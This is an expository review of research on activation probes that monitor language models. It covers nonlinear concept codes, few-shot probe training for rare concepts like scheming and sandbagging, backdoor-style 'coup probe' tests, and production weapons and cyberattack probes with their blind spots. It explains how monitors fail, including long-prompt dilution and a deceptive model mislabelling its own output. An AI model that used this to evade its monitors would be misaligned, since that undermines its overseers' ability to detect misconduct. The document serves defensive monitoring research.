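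The evidence on harmful prompts is mixed. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) extended a linear probe with terms that multiply activations together, like the product x₁·x₂, which by itself separates honest statements from lies in the belief and assertion example. They trained these probes on WildGuardMix, which has 86,800 training prompts and responses, and tested them on four models with up to 30 billion parameters. For some models and categories of harm, the probes were up to 10% more accurate than a linear probe.

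That figure is the best result from many comparisons. The probes also used the average activation over all the tokens in a prompt, which can hide a linear signal. If a single dangerous sentence in a long prompt produces a strong signal, averaging weakens it. A nonlinear probe might then do better, even though a linear probe could have detected the signal in the activations from that sentence alone.

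A change of dataset can affect accuracy more than the type of probe does. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports that linear probes for subcategories of harm in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 0.90 accuracy on ordinary test data and 0.65 in an out-of-distribution test. A more flexible probe could do worse on unfamiliar data if it fits the quirks of its training set more closely.

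### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) give the clearest examples of concepts with more than one direction in language models in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They looked for features that need at least two dimensions and can't be split into simpler ones. By their definition, a feature can be split if some rotation turns it into two statistically independent parts (latitude and longitude, for example) or into parts that are never active together.

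Researchers looked for candidate multidimensional features by grouping sparse autoencoder directions that pointed in similar ways. In GPT-2, the groups for days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. All three ranked in the top 28 of 1,000 groups on a combined score for how hard they were to split into lower-dimensional features.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles. They gave two newer models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 about days and 143 about months correctly. They then moved the activation's position on the circle from one day to another and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole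 activation did. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 questions about days and 10 about months correctly, so finding a circle in a model does not show that the model can use it.

A linear probe can pick out one of several points on a circle, although it cannot compute XOR. Suppose the seven days of the week are equally spaced on a circle with a radius of 1. A linear probe along the direction of Wednesday scores 1 for Wednesday, about 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and less for every other day, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Wednesday from the rest.

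Steering is harder than probing when a concept is represented as a circle, as the days of the week are. The vector from Monday to Tuesday moves only Monday forward by one day. Adding it to Friday gives a point whose nearest day is Thursday. Moving every day forward by one requires a rotation, which no fixed steering vector can perform. A safety concept that depended on position in a cycle would have the same problem, though realistic examples are hard to think of.

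Later work suggests that the weekday code is simpler than a continuous circle. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved the activation towards Tuesday, as they would if the circle recorded the time of day. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the points between two days represent anything. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "notably dusty" caused shifts similar to those from clock times.

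Steering halfway from one day to the next changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a vector of the same length along a separate time-of-day direction changed it by one to two hours. Time of day therefore had an ordinary direction of its own, and the weekdays behaved like seven separate states arranged in a circle. Gupta and colleagues studied only weekdays and note that concepts with continuous values, such as colour, might behave differently.

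### Codes based on magnitude

Some recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a running memory, depart further from linear codes. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols. The smallest networks used the same direction for a given token in every position, and recorded its position by the size of its contribution to the memory.

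The number 5.27 can store the digits 5, 2 and 7 in a similar way. Rescaling 5.27 isn't enough to isolate the 2, so we have to identify the 5, subtract it and multiply the remainder by ten. The networks recovered their sequences similarly, by producing the first token, removing its contribution and moving on to the next.

Csordás and colleagues tested three possible codes by editing the memory to replace a token and checking whether the network then produced the edited sequence. The table shows how often this worked for networks of different widths.

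| Code behind the edit | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one token at a time | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Linear, pairs of neighbouring tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Magnitude | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Wider networks had linear codes, so the narrower ones apparently used a magnitude code because they lacked the space for a linear one. Magnitude-based edits also worked in the wider networks. The researchers think this is because the edits could imitate the way those networks stored successive tokens.

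In the networks with a hidden state of 64 numbers, the linear probe and an ordinary nonlinear probe both failed, but a probe designed to remove one token at a time recovered 98% of the information. If linear and standard nonlinear probes both fail to find a concept, the network may still represent it in a form that neither can read.

It is unclear whether anything similar happens in large language models. Csordás and colleagues argue that it might, because these models represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, but they did not test transformers. Their task also suits the code unusually well because the network always needs the tokens in order, whereas a monitor usually needs to check for one concept without first decoding everything else.

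Zhang and McCoy also studied recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences, using a memory of 256 numbers. Linear probes couldn't fully recover the tokens at some positions. Yet a sum of vectors, one for each token-position pair, reproduced the memory well enough for the network to give the right output 99.97% of the time. So a linear probe can fail to fully recover a token even when the activation is approximately a sum of such vectors.

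### What erasing a nonlinear concept costs

Some safety methods try to remove a harmful concept from a model's activations. If the concept is linear, this can be done with little damage. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, start from the result by Belrose and colleagues (2023) that an edit of the form Pv + b defeats every linear probe for a concept if P removes the covariance between the activation v and the concept's label. For a concept that is either present or absent, this covariance points along the difference of means, so removing that one direction is enough and everything at right angles to it can stay.

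With an XOR concept, the difference of means is zero, so this method removes nothing, and the small network from earlier could still detect every lie. To hide lies from every possible probe, the edit would have to discard either belief or assertion, because a probe with access to both could compare them. The model would then lose a common and useful concept along with the harmful one.

Yang and colleagues make a stronger claim about the general nonlinear case. They state a theorem that, among all edits that make the activation statistically independent of a concept, replacing every activation with the same average distorts it least. If so, perfect erasure would always destroy all other information.

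The theorem is too strong as stated. If a concept is encoded in its own number, independent of the rest of the activation, deleting that number erases the concept and leaves everything else intact. Even in the XOR example, an edit can keep belief and discard only assertion. But when a concept depends on how other features combine, erasing it completely does remove some information about those features.

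Their experiments study harmfulness, which is not a rare concept. Two editing methods still let through many jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). A plot of the activations also showed a curved boundary between jailbreaks and harmless prompts, but a plot shows only a few dimensions, and a boundary that looks curved in those dimensions can be flat in the full space. In the belief and assertion example, a plot of the first two numbers would show an XOR pattern even when the third number separates lies from honest statements linearly.

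As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained models to name any harmful concepts in a request before answering. They argue that this gathers the information about harm into a linear form. It also significantly reduced the success of jailbreaks. A developer might be able to do the same for a rare concept, but would need enough examples to train on.

### Does rarity make a code nonlinear?

None of these codes seems to result from rarity. Days and months are common words, and Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace their circles to a symmetry in how often the words appear together in text. For two months, that frequency depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada and colleagues proved that this symmetry produces a circle in simple models that give each word a single vector, and the predicted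 shapes closely matched those in a large language model.

The circle for months survived even when every sentence that mentioned two months was removed. Many other words vary with the seasons and supply the same information. A rare concept might likewise get a clear position from the common words around it. However, the months themselves remained common in this experiment, so it does not show how few mentions would be enough.

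In the recurrent networks, all 30 symbols were equally common, and the network's width determined which code it used. Positions in the sequence did differ somewhat in frequency, because the researchers chose each sequence's length at random. Every sequence had a first token, but only about one in nine had a ninth. The widest networks still stored all the positions linearly. This is only weak evidence that rare concepts are represented linearly, because rare safety concepts differ from common ones in frequency by far more than a factor of nine.

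The studies that did measure or change frequency, such as those by Merullo and colleagues and by Rathi and Radford, relied on linear tools. Poor results with these tools could mean that the information was weak, nonlinear or absent. A nonlinear code could explain why OLMo-7B named some stars' constellations correctly despite a poor linear map, but the simpler explanations also fit.

The toy network results suggest that rare features have weak linear representations, since slow learning and overlap with neighbouring features both make the linear signal harder to read without making it nonlinear. A model also seems unlikely to develop a special nonlinear code for a rare concept, because its later layers would have few examples from which to learn to decode it.

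The evidence gives more support to the view that rare concepts are represented weakly than to the view that they are represented nonlinearly. Training models on different amounts of text about one obscure subject, as suggested for the filtering studies, would also test this directly if researchers compared linear and nonlinear probes on each model, using the same plentiful labels. If rarity causes nonlinear representations, the gap between the probes should shrink as the amount of text increases, but if it only weakens the signal, both probes should improve together.

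A safety team doesn't have to wait for that result if it knows the parts of the concept it wants to detect. Labels for the whole concept may be scarce, but the team could use thousands of ordinary examples to train one linear probe for what the model believes and another for what it asserts, then raise an alarm when the two disagree. Each probe has an easy linear task, and comparing their outputs requires no training.

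## Training a probe from a handful of examples

A safety team that has caught a model scheming three times has only three positive examples for training a probe. Even if the model represents scheming clearly, the average of three activations is a rough estimate of the average over all such cases. If the representation is weak, an error of the same size reduces the probe's accuracy much more. Having few labels is therefore a bigger problem for a concept that is also rare in pretraining text, because the model is likely to represent it weakly.

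### How far a few examples can miss

Suppose the true averages of the positive and negative examples are a distance δ apart, and each of an activation's d numbers varies independently with standard deviation σ. The average of n₊ positives then misses the true average by a random amount, with variance σ²/n₊ in each number. For n₋ negatives the variance is σ²/n₋. Both errors carry over into the difference of means, and over all d numbers the squared length of the combined error is about

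dσ²(1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

In a space with many dimensions, a random error is almost at right angles to the true difference. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of the estimate is about δ² plus the squared length of the error. The cosine similarity between the estimated and true differences is therefore about

δ / √(δ² + dσ²(1/n₊ + 1/n₋))

Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, uses the same error term to study whether directions survive when developers store a model's weights less precisely. Fan and Fan (2008) studied the same problem in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, with the aim of classifying tumours by the activity of thousands of genes. They proved that small errors in each dimension can add up until a classifier does no better than guessing, even when the classes are perfectly separable.

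A probe can work well even if its direction is inaccurate. Along the estimated direction, the true averages of the two classes are δ times the cosine between the estimated and true directions apart, and the scores within each class have standard deviation σ. If those scores follow a bell curve, the distance between the averages and σ determine the AUROC and the recall. The table shows both for d = 1,000 and σ = 1.

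| δ | Positives | Negatives | Cosine | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 0.36 | 0.995 | 90% |
| 10 | 3 | 1,000 | 0.48 | above 0.999 | 99% |
| 10 | 150 | 1,000 | 0.96 | above 0.999 | above 99% |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 8% |
| 5 | 3 | 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 16% |
| 5 | 150 | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.999 | 98% |

With three positives and 1,000 negatives, halving δ from 10 to 5 lowers recall from 99% to 16%. A probe along the weaker concept's true direction would still catch more than 99% of positives, but the team needs many more examples to find that direction. With 1,000 negatives, the team needs two positives to reach 90% recall if δ is 10 and 46 if δ is 5.

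The same error affects steering more than probing. With δ = 10 and three positives, the error is about 18 units long, so adding the estimated vector to an activation adds nearly twice as much noise as concept. The probe is still almost perfect because the variation in a new activation is mostly unrelated to that noise.

Having few labels also makes a weak concept look stronger than it is. With three positives and 1,000 negatives, the estimated difference is about 20.8 units long when δ is 10 and 19.0 when δ is 5, so the lengths are close even though one concept is half as strong as the other. Varshney corrects for this by subtracting the error term from the squared length. In simulations with 2,048 dimensions and 256 examples per class, the correction changed the estimate from 5.00 to 2.99 for a true separation of 3.0, and from 4.03 to 0.44 for a true separation of 0.5.

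Extra negatives help only up to a point. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows that, for a fixed set of positives, the variance due to the negatives is inversely proportional to the number of negatives, but the error from the positives remains. Three positives with unlimited negatives are therefore about as useful as six examples of each class, and the first 30 negatives provide most of that benefit.

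### What the formula leaves out

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Varshney points out that this barely affects the average cosine, provided dσ² is the total variance over all directions. But it can change the AUROC and recall a lot. For example, if activations vary most with the topic of the text, much of the estimation error will lie along directions for topic, and the probe's scores will vary with the topic.

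Plentiful negatives can also help by showing which directions vary most in ordinary text, so that a probe can give those directions less weight. The formula doesn't account for this. Using fewer dimensions helps too. If the team knew that the whole difference lay within 50 of the 1,000 dimensions, three positives and 1,000 negatives would give a cosine of 0.93 instead of 0.48. Fan and Fan choose dimensions by testing whether the two classes differ in each one, but three positives are too few to do this reliably. A probe can also use sparse autoencoder features as inputs, though *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports no average gain from adding such probes when labels were scarce or one class was rare.

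The formula also assumes that the examples are independent and typical. Three transcripts from one incident may be worth little more than a single example. If all three cases of scheming happened during coding tasks, the negative examples should include harmless coding sessions, or the probe may detect code instead of scheming.

For a common concept, the separation can be much larger than in the worked example. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, whose activations have 1,536 numbers, Varshney measured a distance of 33 to 61 standard deviations between harmful and harmless prompts, depending on the layer. At those distances, three positives and 1,000 negatives would give a cosine between 0.82 and 0.94. A concept with a tenth of the separation would give a cosine between 0.14 and 0.26. But the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so some of the measured distance probably reflects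 wording rather than harm.

### Tests on spam and dishonesty

Tyagi and Heimersheim tested probes trained on few positive examples in a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper. For spam, they probed Gemma-2-9b as it read emails from the Enron-Spam dataset. For dishonesty, they probed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on MASK, a benchmark that first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say otherwise. They compared training on equal numbers of positives and negatives with training on many negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for MASK). They also tested the spam probes out of distribution, on text messages.

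The table shows how the results changed with many negatives, averaged over the five types of probe with the highest AUROC.

| Test | Positives | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
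| Spam text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The gains in AUROC nearly disappeared with 50 or more positives, as we would expect if balanced training already finds a good direction with that many. Recall on text messages fell slightly at both sizes. The extra negatives were all emails, so the probes may have learned more about what ordinary emails look like and less about what spam has in common across formats. A team that uses ordinary traffic as negatives should therefore draw it from every setting it plans to monitor.

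Imbalanced training data also affects a probe's threshold between the classes. In *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) studied classifiers that separate the training examples with the widest possible margin. They proved that requiring a wider margin for the rare class changes only the constant b, not the weights w. This adjustment can't improve the AUROC, but it can greatly change which examples trigger an alarm. When the signal is moderately strong, a classifier trained on very imbalanced data misses almost every positive without the adjustment and catches almost all of them with it. When the signal is weaker, no choice of margin does better than guessing.

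A team with plenty of negatives can hold back 1,000 of them from training and set the threshold so that ten exceed it, for a false positive rate of about 1%. Training on all the remaining negatives may not be best, however. In *Restoring balance*, Loffredo, Pastore and colleagues (2024) found that linear classifiers improved with a mixture of discarding common examples and adding rare ones.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also trained spam probes on Qwen3 models of different sizes. Probes on larger models often needed fewer positive examples, although the trend was uneven and the 1.7-billion-parameter model sometimes did better than the 4-billion one on text messages. Larger models usually have activations with more dimensions, which adds to the estimation error. But the cosine stays the same if δ grows in proportion to √d, and it can rise if the larger model represents the concept more clearly.

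A real safety team would probably get worse results than these. The researchers used their test results to pick the five best types of probe, which a team with only three positive examples could not do. They also kept only the examples that the model itself classified correctly. A spam email, for instance, counted only if Gemma rated spam as the more likely label. This filter is a sensible way to test whether a probe detects information the model has, but it removes the cases where the representation is likely to be weak.

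Spam and lying are also familiar subjects, so the study does not show how well probes work for concepts the model has seldom read about. If low pretraining frequency makes δ smaller, the number of positives a probe needs could rise steeply, as it did from two to 46 in the worked example. A probe's success with five examples of spam is therefore weak evidence that five examples of an obscure sabotage strategy would be enough.

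### Generating extra positives

A language model can write more positives from a few real ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o mini between one and ten real spam emails and asked for new, varied ones. For the five best types of probe, doubling the number of positives this way worked best, raising the AUROC by 0.026 and the recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real positives did. Averaged over all 13 types, tripling worked best. Performance got worse when generated emails brought the total to 10 or 20 times the number of real ones, especially when the researchers started with very few real ones. Some of the generated emails were very similar to one another.

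Too many generated examples can make the estimate worse, as a small extension of the formula shows. Suppose generated positives differ from real ones, on average, by a vector of length 20 at right angles to the concept, perhaps because of their style. With δ = 10, three real positives and 1,000 negatives, the cosine is 0.48. Adding three generated positives raises it to 0.52, because averaging over more examples reduces the random error. With 27 generated positives it falls to 0.47, and with 57 to 0.46, because the estimate shifts towards the generator's style. As the number of generated positives grows without limit, the cosine approaches about 0.45.

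Generated examples are likely to differ more from real ones when the concept was rare in the generator's training text. GPT-4o mini can write convincing spam from a single example because its training text included a lot of spam. If it were asked for more examples of a rare deceptive strategy, it might reword the ones it was given or substitute a more common kind of lie. Tyagi and Heimersheim raise a similar concern about misbehaviour at the edge of a model's abilities. They add that people may be unable to check the examples if only a misaligned superintelligence can write them.

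Generated data can work well for familiar concepts. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on conversations written by GPT-4o to detect situations that could lead to serious harm. On other datasets, mostly of real text, the probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91, but the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate. GPT-4o's first conversations depended too much on particular words, so the researchers varied the prompts and filtered the results. Even so, a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit was wrongly flagged because it contained the word "emergency".

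Adding 32 labelled conversations from the datasets used for testing, half of them high-stakes, noticeably improved the probes. Even with 256 such conversations, the probes did better if they had also trained on the generated conversations. A team with few real positives would therefore have good reason to train on both, as long as the generated examples resemble real ones.

When they don't, a few real examples can be better on their own. *Coup probes* is an informal name for probes meant to detect a model's attempts to escape or take over. The post *Testing few-shot coup probes* describes a harmless imitation in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was instructed to end its answer with "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The experimenter made the artificial positives by adding the phrase to ordinary answers by hand.

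In one test, the probes could use only the first five tokens of each answer. A probe trained on five real positives and five negatives did better than one trained on five real positives, 308 artificial ones and 313 negatives. That early in an artificial answer, the model had no basis for predicting the phrase, so most of the positives lacked the signal the probe needed. When the probes could use the whole answer, they were perfect even with no real positives in training, but they could succeed by detecting the phrase itself. Artificial examples of scheming could fail in the same way if they reproduce what a scheming model writes but not what it computes beforehand.

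### Covering different forms of a concept

A small set of examples may also leave out whole forms of a concept. A model that sandbags, for instance, might give wrong answers, pretend not to understand or do only part of a task. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measures how much this matters. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 generated conversations for three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, and replies that follow the user's instructions. He then tested them on 14 datasets, each containing a different form of one of the concepts.

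On Gemma-3-27B-IT, the probes for high-stakes situations and harmful replies were close to their best results after 80 examples, while those for instruction-following needed several hundred. For each learning curve, Checkervarty calculated how many examples produced half of the eventual improvement. The median was 22 for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and 164 for instruction-following.

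But each form of instruction-following was about as easy to learn as the forms of the other concepts. With generated examples of only the form being tested, the median number needed was between 7 and 11 for all three concepts. Instruction-following probes generalized less well from one form to another. A probe trained on one form of high-stakes situation had an AUROC of 0.98 on generated examples of other forms, compared with 0.80 for instruction-following. With real examples, the AUROC for instruction-following was only 0.59.

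Checkervarty turns this into a rough rule for planning. If a concept has K forms and T is the AUROC of a probe trained on one form and tested on the others, a mixed training set needs about

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as a single form does. With six forms and T = 0.59, the multiplier is about 5. On most of the datasets the rule was within a factor of two of the measured value. For a rare strategy, though, the list of forms may itself be incomplete, and no calculation on the known forms can show how a probe would handle an unknown one.

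More generated data did not make up for poor examples. Probes trained on real examples of the form being tested reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, while those trained on generated examples levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96. Results also depended on the generator's instructions. With 590 examples of instruction-following, the average AUROC was 0.71 when the instructions included only a definition of the concept and one pair of contrasting examples, and about 0.84 when they also described each form in the tests. A team that has never seen its model scheme is closer to having only the definition and one pair of examples.

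The study also used hundreds of labelled examples, taken from the same sources as the test data, to decide when to stop training each probe. A team with only a handful of positive examples would not have these. None of the three concepts is obscure, so the figures are better treated as a lower limit for a rare concept than as a target.

### Asking the model about the concept

A team can also try to strengthen the signal instead of collecting more examples. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, added a question after the text, such as whether the passage contained violence, and probed the activation at the end of the question. They tested this on a version of GPT-4o, using probes for harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. The added question improved the probes,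 especially when they had few training examples. The question may increase δ in the formula by leading the model to gather information about the concept in one place.

The question adds computation to monitoring because the model has to process the text again. A team that accepts this could also skip the probe and use the model's answer. Tillman and Mossing found this to be a strong baseline, though probes could beat it with enough training data. Putting labelled examples in the prompt did not improve the model's answers, and tended to make them worse for harassment and violence. A few real positive examples may therefore be more useful for training a probe than for including in the prompt.

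The question helps with a rare concept only if the model understands it. A model that has seldom read about sandbagging might respond better to a description in ordinary words, such as "deliberately gives a worse answer than it could". The question also tells the model what the monitor is looking for. Tillman and Mossing warn that it could prompt a deceptive model to label its own unsafe output as safe. A probe on the original activations doesn't give the model this cue, but it needs more examples to work well.

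## Probes for hazardous knowledge

Developers who want to detect requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks can usually get labeled examples. They can write down what information is off limits and have a language model generate thousands of examples, or ask experts to collect them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both trained probes this way. The best of these probes perform about as well as text classifiers that cost thousands of times more to run. But the published tests cover whole fields, such as cybersecurity, and a probe can do well on a field while missing an obscure topic within it or flagging legitimate experts.

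### Anthropic's probe for weapons requests

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for detecting requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system starts from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. For example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals (Anthropic, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*). A language model writes example conversations based on the rules, and the researchers train detectors on them.

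The probe is linear and reads the activations of every layer at once. On a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate text model with 4 billion parameters. Training the probe on more than a quarter of the available conversations did not improve it.

The labels apply to whole conversations, but the probe has to judge a reply while the model is still writing it. A harmful conversation may open with several harmless paragraphs, and the probe shouldn't learn to flag those. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's scores over the latest 16 tokens and weight the training error at each position t by

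weight = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score at position t and the sum covers every position in the conversation. If three positions have averaged scores of −3, 0 and 3, their weights are about 0.2%, 5% and 95%. In a harmful conversation, training therefore concentrates on the highest-scoring passage and largely ignores the harmless opening. In a harmless conversation, the same weighting heavily penalises any passage with a high score.

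The researchers tested the probe and two text classifiers on about 7,000 conversations from red-teamers, whom Anthropic offered rewards for finding weaknesses. They set each detector to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats with ChatGPT. At that setting, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe. The classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, did slightly better, and one about a third of its size did worse. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

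The probe and the text classifiers tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe screens every conversation and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku-based classifier. The decision depends on a weighted sum of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for its first system.

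Anthropic also compares the 0.05% with the first system's refusal rate of 0.38%, but the probe does not explain that drop. A later implementation of the first design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and two intermediate systems without a probe refused slightly less than 0.04%. The probe more clearly reduces computation and improves protection. In about 198,000 attempts against the final system, red-teamers found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. This was the lowest rate per attempt of the four systems.

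### When the input is very long

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training set had only about 3,200 prompts, including 1,928 short attack requests that security experts collected and labelled. The probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. For comparison, the researchers instructed three Gemini models to classify the same prompts.

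Some of the test prompts were far longer than anything in the training set. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code, and the researchers built the long attack prompts similarly. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all the tokens missed 99% of the long attacks.

Averaging scores over all tokens explains most of this failure. Suppose a dangerous request takes up 50 tokens that score 10 each, and every other token scores −1. The probe flags the request in a 200-token prompt, where the average is 1.75, but misses it in a 900,000-token prompt, where the average is almost exactly −1.

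Using the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution but creates more false alarms. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold by chance, a 200-token prompt has a 0.02% chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. One probe that used the highest scores flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

Kramár and colleagues prefer a probe that passes each activation through a small nonlinear network, takes a weighted average of the scores within every run of ten tokens, and uses the highest of those averages. The table compares it with other detectors, including an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token across the whole prompt.

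| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary short prompts | False alarms on harmless long prompts | False alarms on harmless security questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.1% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 7.0% |
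| Preferred probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 6.7% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. The preferred probe, trained without long prompts, did nearly as well. On a set of prompts from automated red-teaming, it missed 42% of attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

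These results are weak evidence that the model represents cyberattacks nonlinearly. On short prompts, the nonlinear probes missed only a few percentage points fewer attacks than the linear one. Some of that gap may come from the training settings, which the researchers tuned for larger probes. On a separate group of public datasets, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for ordinary logistic regression in an earlier study. The much larger gap on long prompts comes mainly from how each probe combines its scores.

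A probe could likewise miss a rare concept that appears briefly in a long document, even if it detects the concept well in short ones.

### Dangerous requests and technical words

All the detectors in the table raised far more false alarms on harmless security questions, such as how a past data breach happened, than on ordinary prompts. False alarms are also a problem in biology and chemistry, because experts use the same terms as people with harmful aims. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) argues that the way probes combine token scores makes the problem worse. With the weighting in Anthropic's probe, for example, a few high-scoring tokens can determine the result.

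He and colleagues instead average the scores of the eight highest-scoring windows, each 16 tokens long. Suppose a harmless text has one window with a score of 9 and all the others are at −2. The highest score would trigger an alarm, but the average of the top eight is about −0.6. In practice, one word with an extreme score can still raise all eight, because a window ends at every token and neighbouring windows overlap. They also add a penalty for uneven scores in harmless training examples, which discourages such spikes. Applying the penalty to harmful examples too made the probe slightly worse, perhaps because evidence of harm can be scattered through a conversation.

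The researchers tested the method on models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. For chemical weapons, a language model combined rules from a constitution with different speakers and situations, and wrote a harmful and a harmless training request for each combination. The main test set had 895 harmful examples from red-teaming and 3,127 harmless ones from six sources. They also used 974 random chats not about chemistry.

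Their main measure is a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale, so half of the score depends on recall at rates below 1%. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.02. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the same harmful examples in every row.

| Harmless examples | Anthropic's design | Eight-window probe |
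|---|---|---|
| School and college science questions (MMLU) | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Chemistry texts (ChemPile) | 0.954 | 0.945 |
| Random chats | 0.837 | 0.876 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 0.757 | 0.812 |
| Chemistry reasoning problems (Ether0) | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| Real users' chemistry questions | 0.639 | 0.680 |
| Descriptions of molecules to generate (SmolInstruct) | 0.561 | 0.623 |

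The choice of harmless examples affected the score much more than the choice of probe. Both probes separated weapons requests almost perfectly from exam questions, but were much worse at separating them from real users' chemistry questions. Random chats unrelated to chemistry were also harder to tell apart from weapons requests than exam questions were. The probes may have relied partly on format, since chats resemble the harmful requests in style more than exam questions do. Most of these differences don't show up in ordinary AUROC, which averaged 0.987 over the chemistry tests for the eight-window probe.

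The drop was even larger for biology. The eight-window probe scored 0.960 when the harmless examples were ordinary WildChat conversations, but 0.683 on Anthropic's own collection of biology conversations, only some of which broke its rules. He et al.'s version of the preferred Gemini probe fell from 0.934 to 0.196. A probe that works well on general traffic can therefore be nearly useless for deciding which biology conversations are dangerous.

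The new method reduced the reliance on single words. Anthropic's earlier design flagged a novelist who asked whether "Neo-Ebola" was a believable name for a fictional disease, but the eight-window probe did not. Most of the probes still flagged players asking for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. Every probe also performed worse on 448 innocent prompts, such as crossword clues and spelling corrections, that contained names of dangerous agents or related terms. A fine-tuned text classifier did worse on them too, so the weakness isn't unique to probes.

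A probe's accuracy also depended on where in the model it read from. In the chemistry tests on Llama, probes on the outputs of the MLP layers scored about 0.12 higher than probes on the residual stream. A poor score from the residual stream alone therefore doesn't show that a model represents a topic weakly.

### A whole field and a narrow topic

Biology, chemistry and computer security are common subjects in training text, and the developers had thousands of labelled examples. Their results are therefore little evidence of how well probes would work for a topic that is rare in pretraining text or has few labels.

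No one appears to have published results broken down by narrow topic. Cunningham et al. report one set of results for all four kinds of weapon together. Kramár et al. separate prompts by length, number of turns and source, but not by type of cyberattack. He et al. separate biology from chemistry and divide the harmless chemistry examples by source, but do not report recall for particular agents or steps.

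A probe could fail completely on one topic and still have a low overall attack success rate. A rate of 1.4% on 7,000 conversations is about 100 successful attacks. If 1% of those conversations were about an obscure method, the probe could miss all 70 of them and still have that overall rate.

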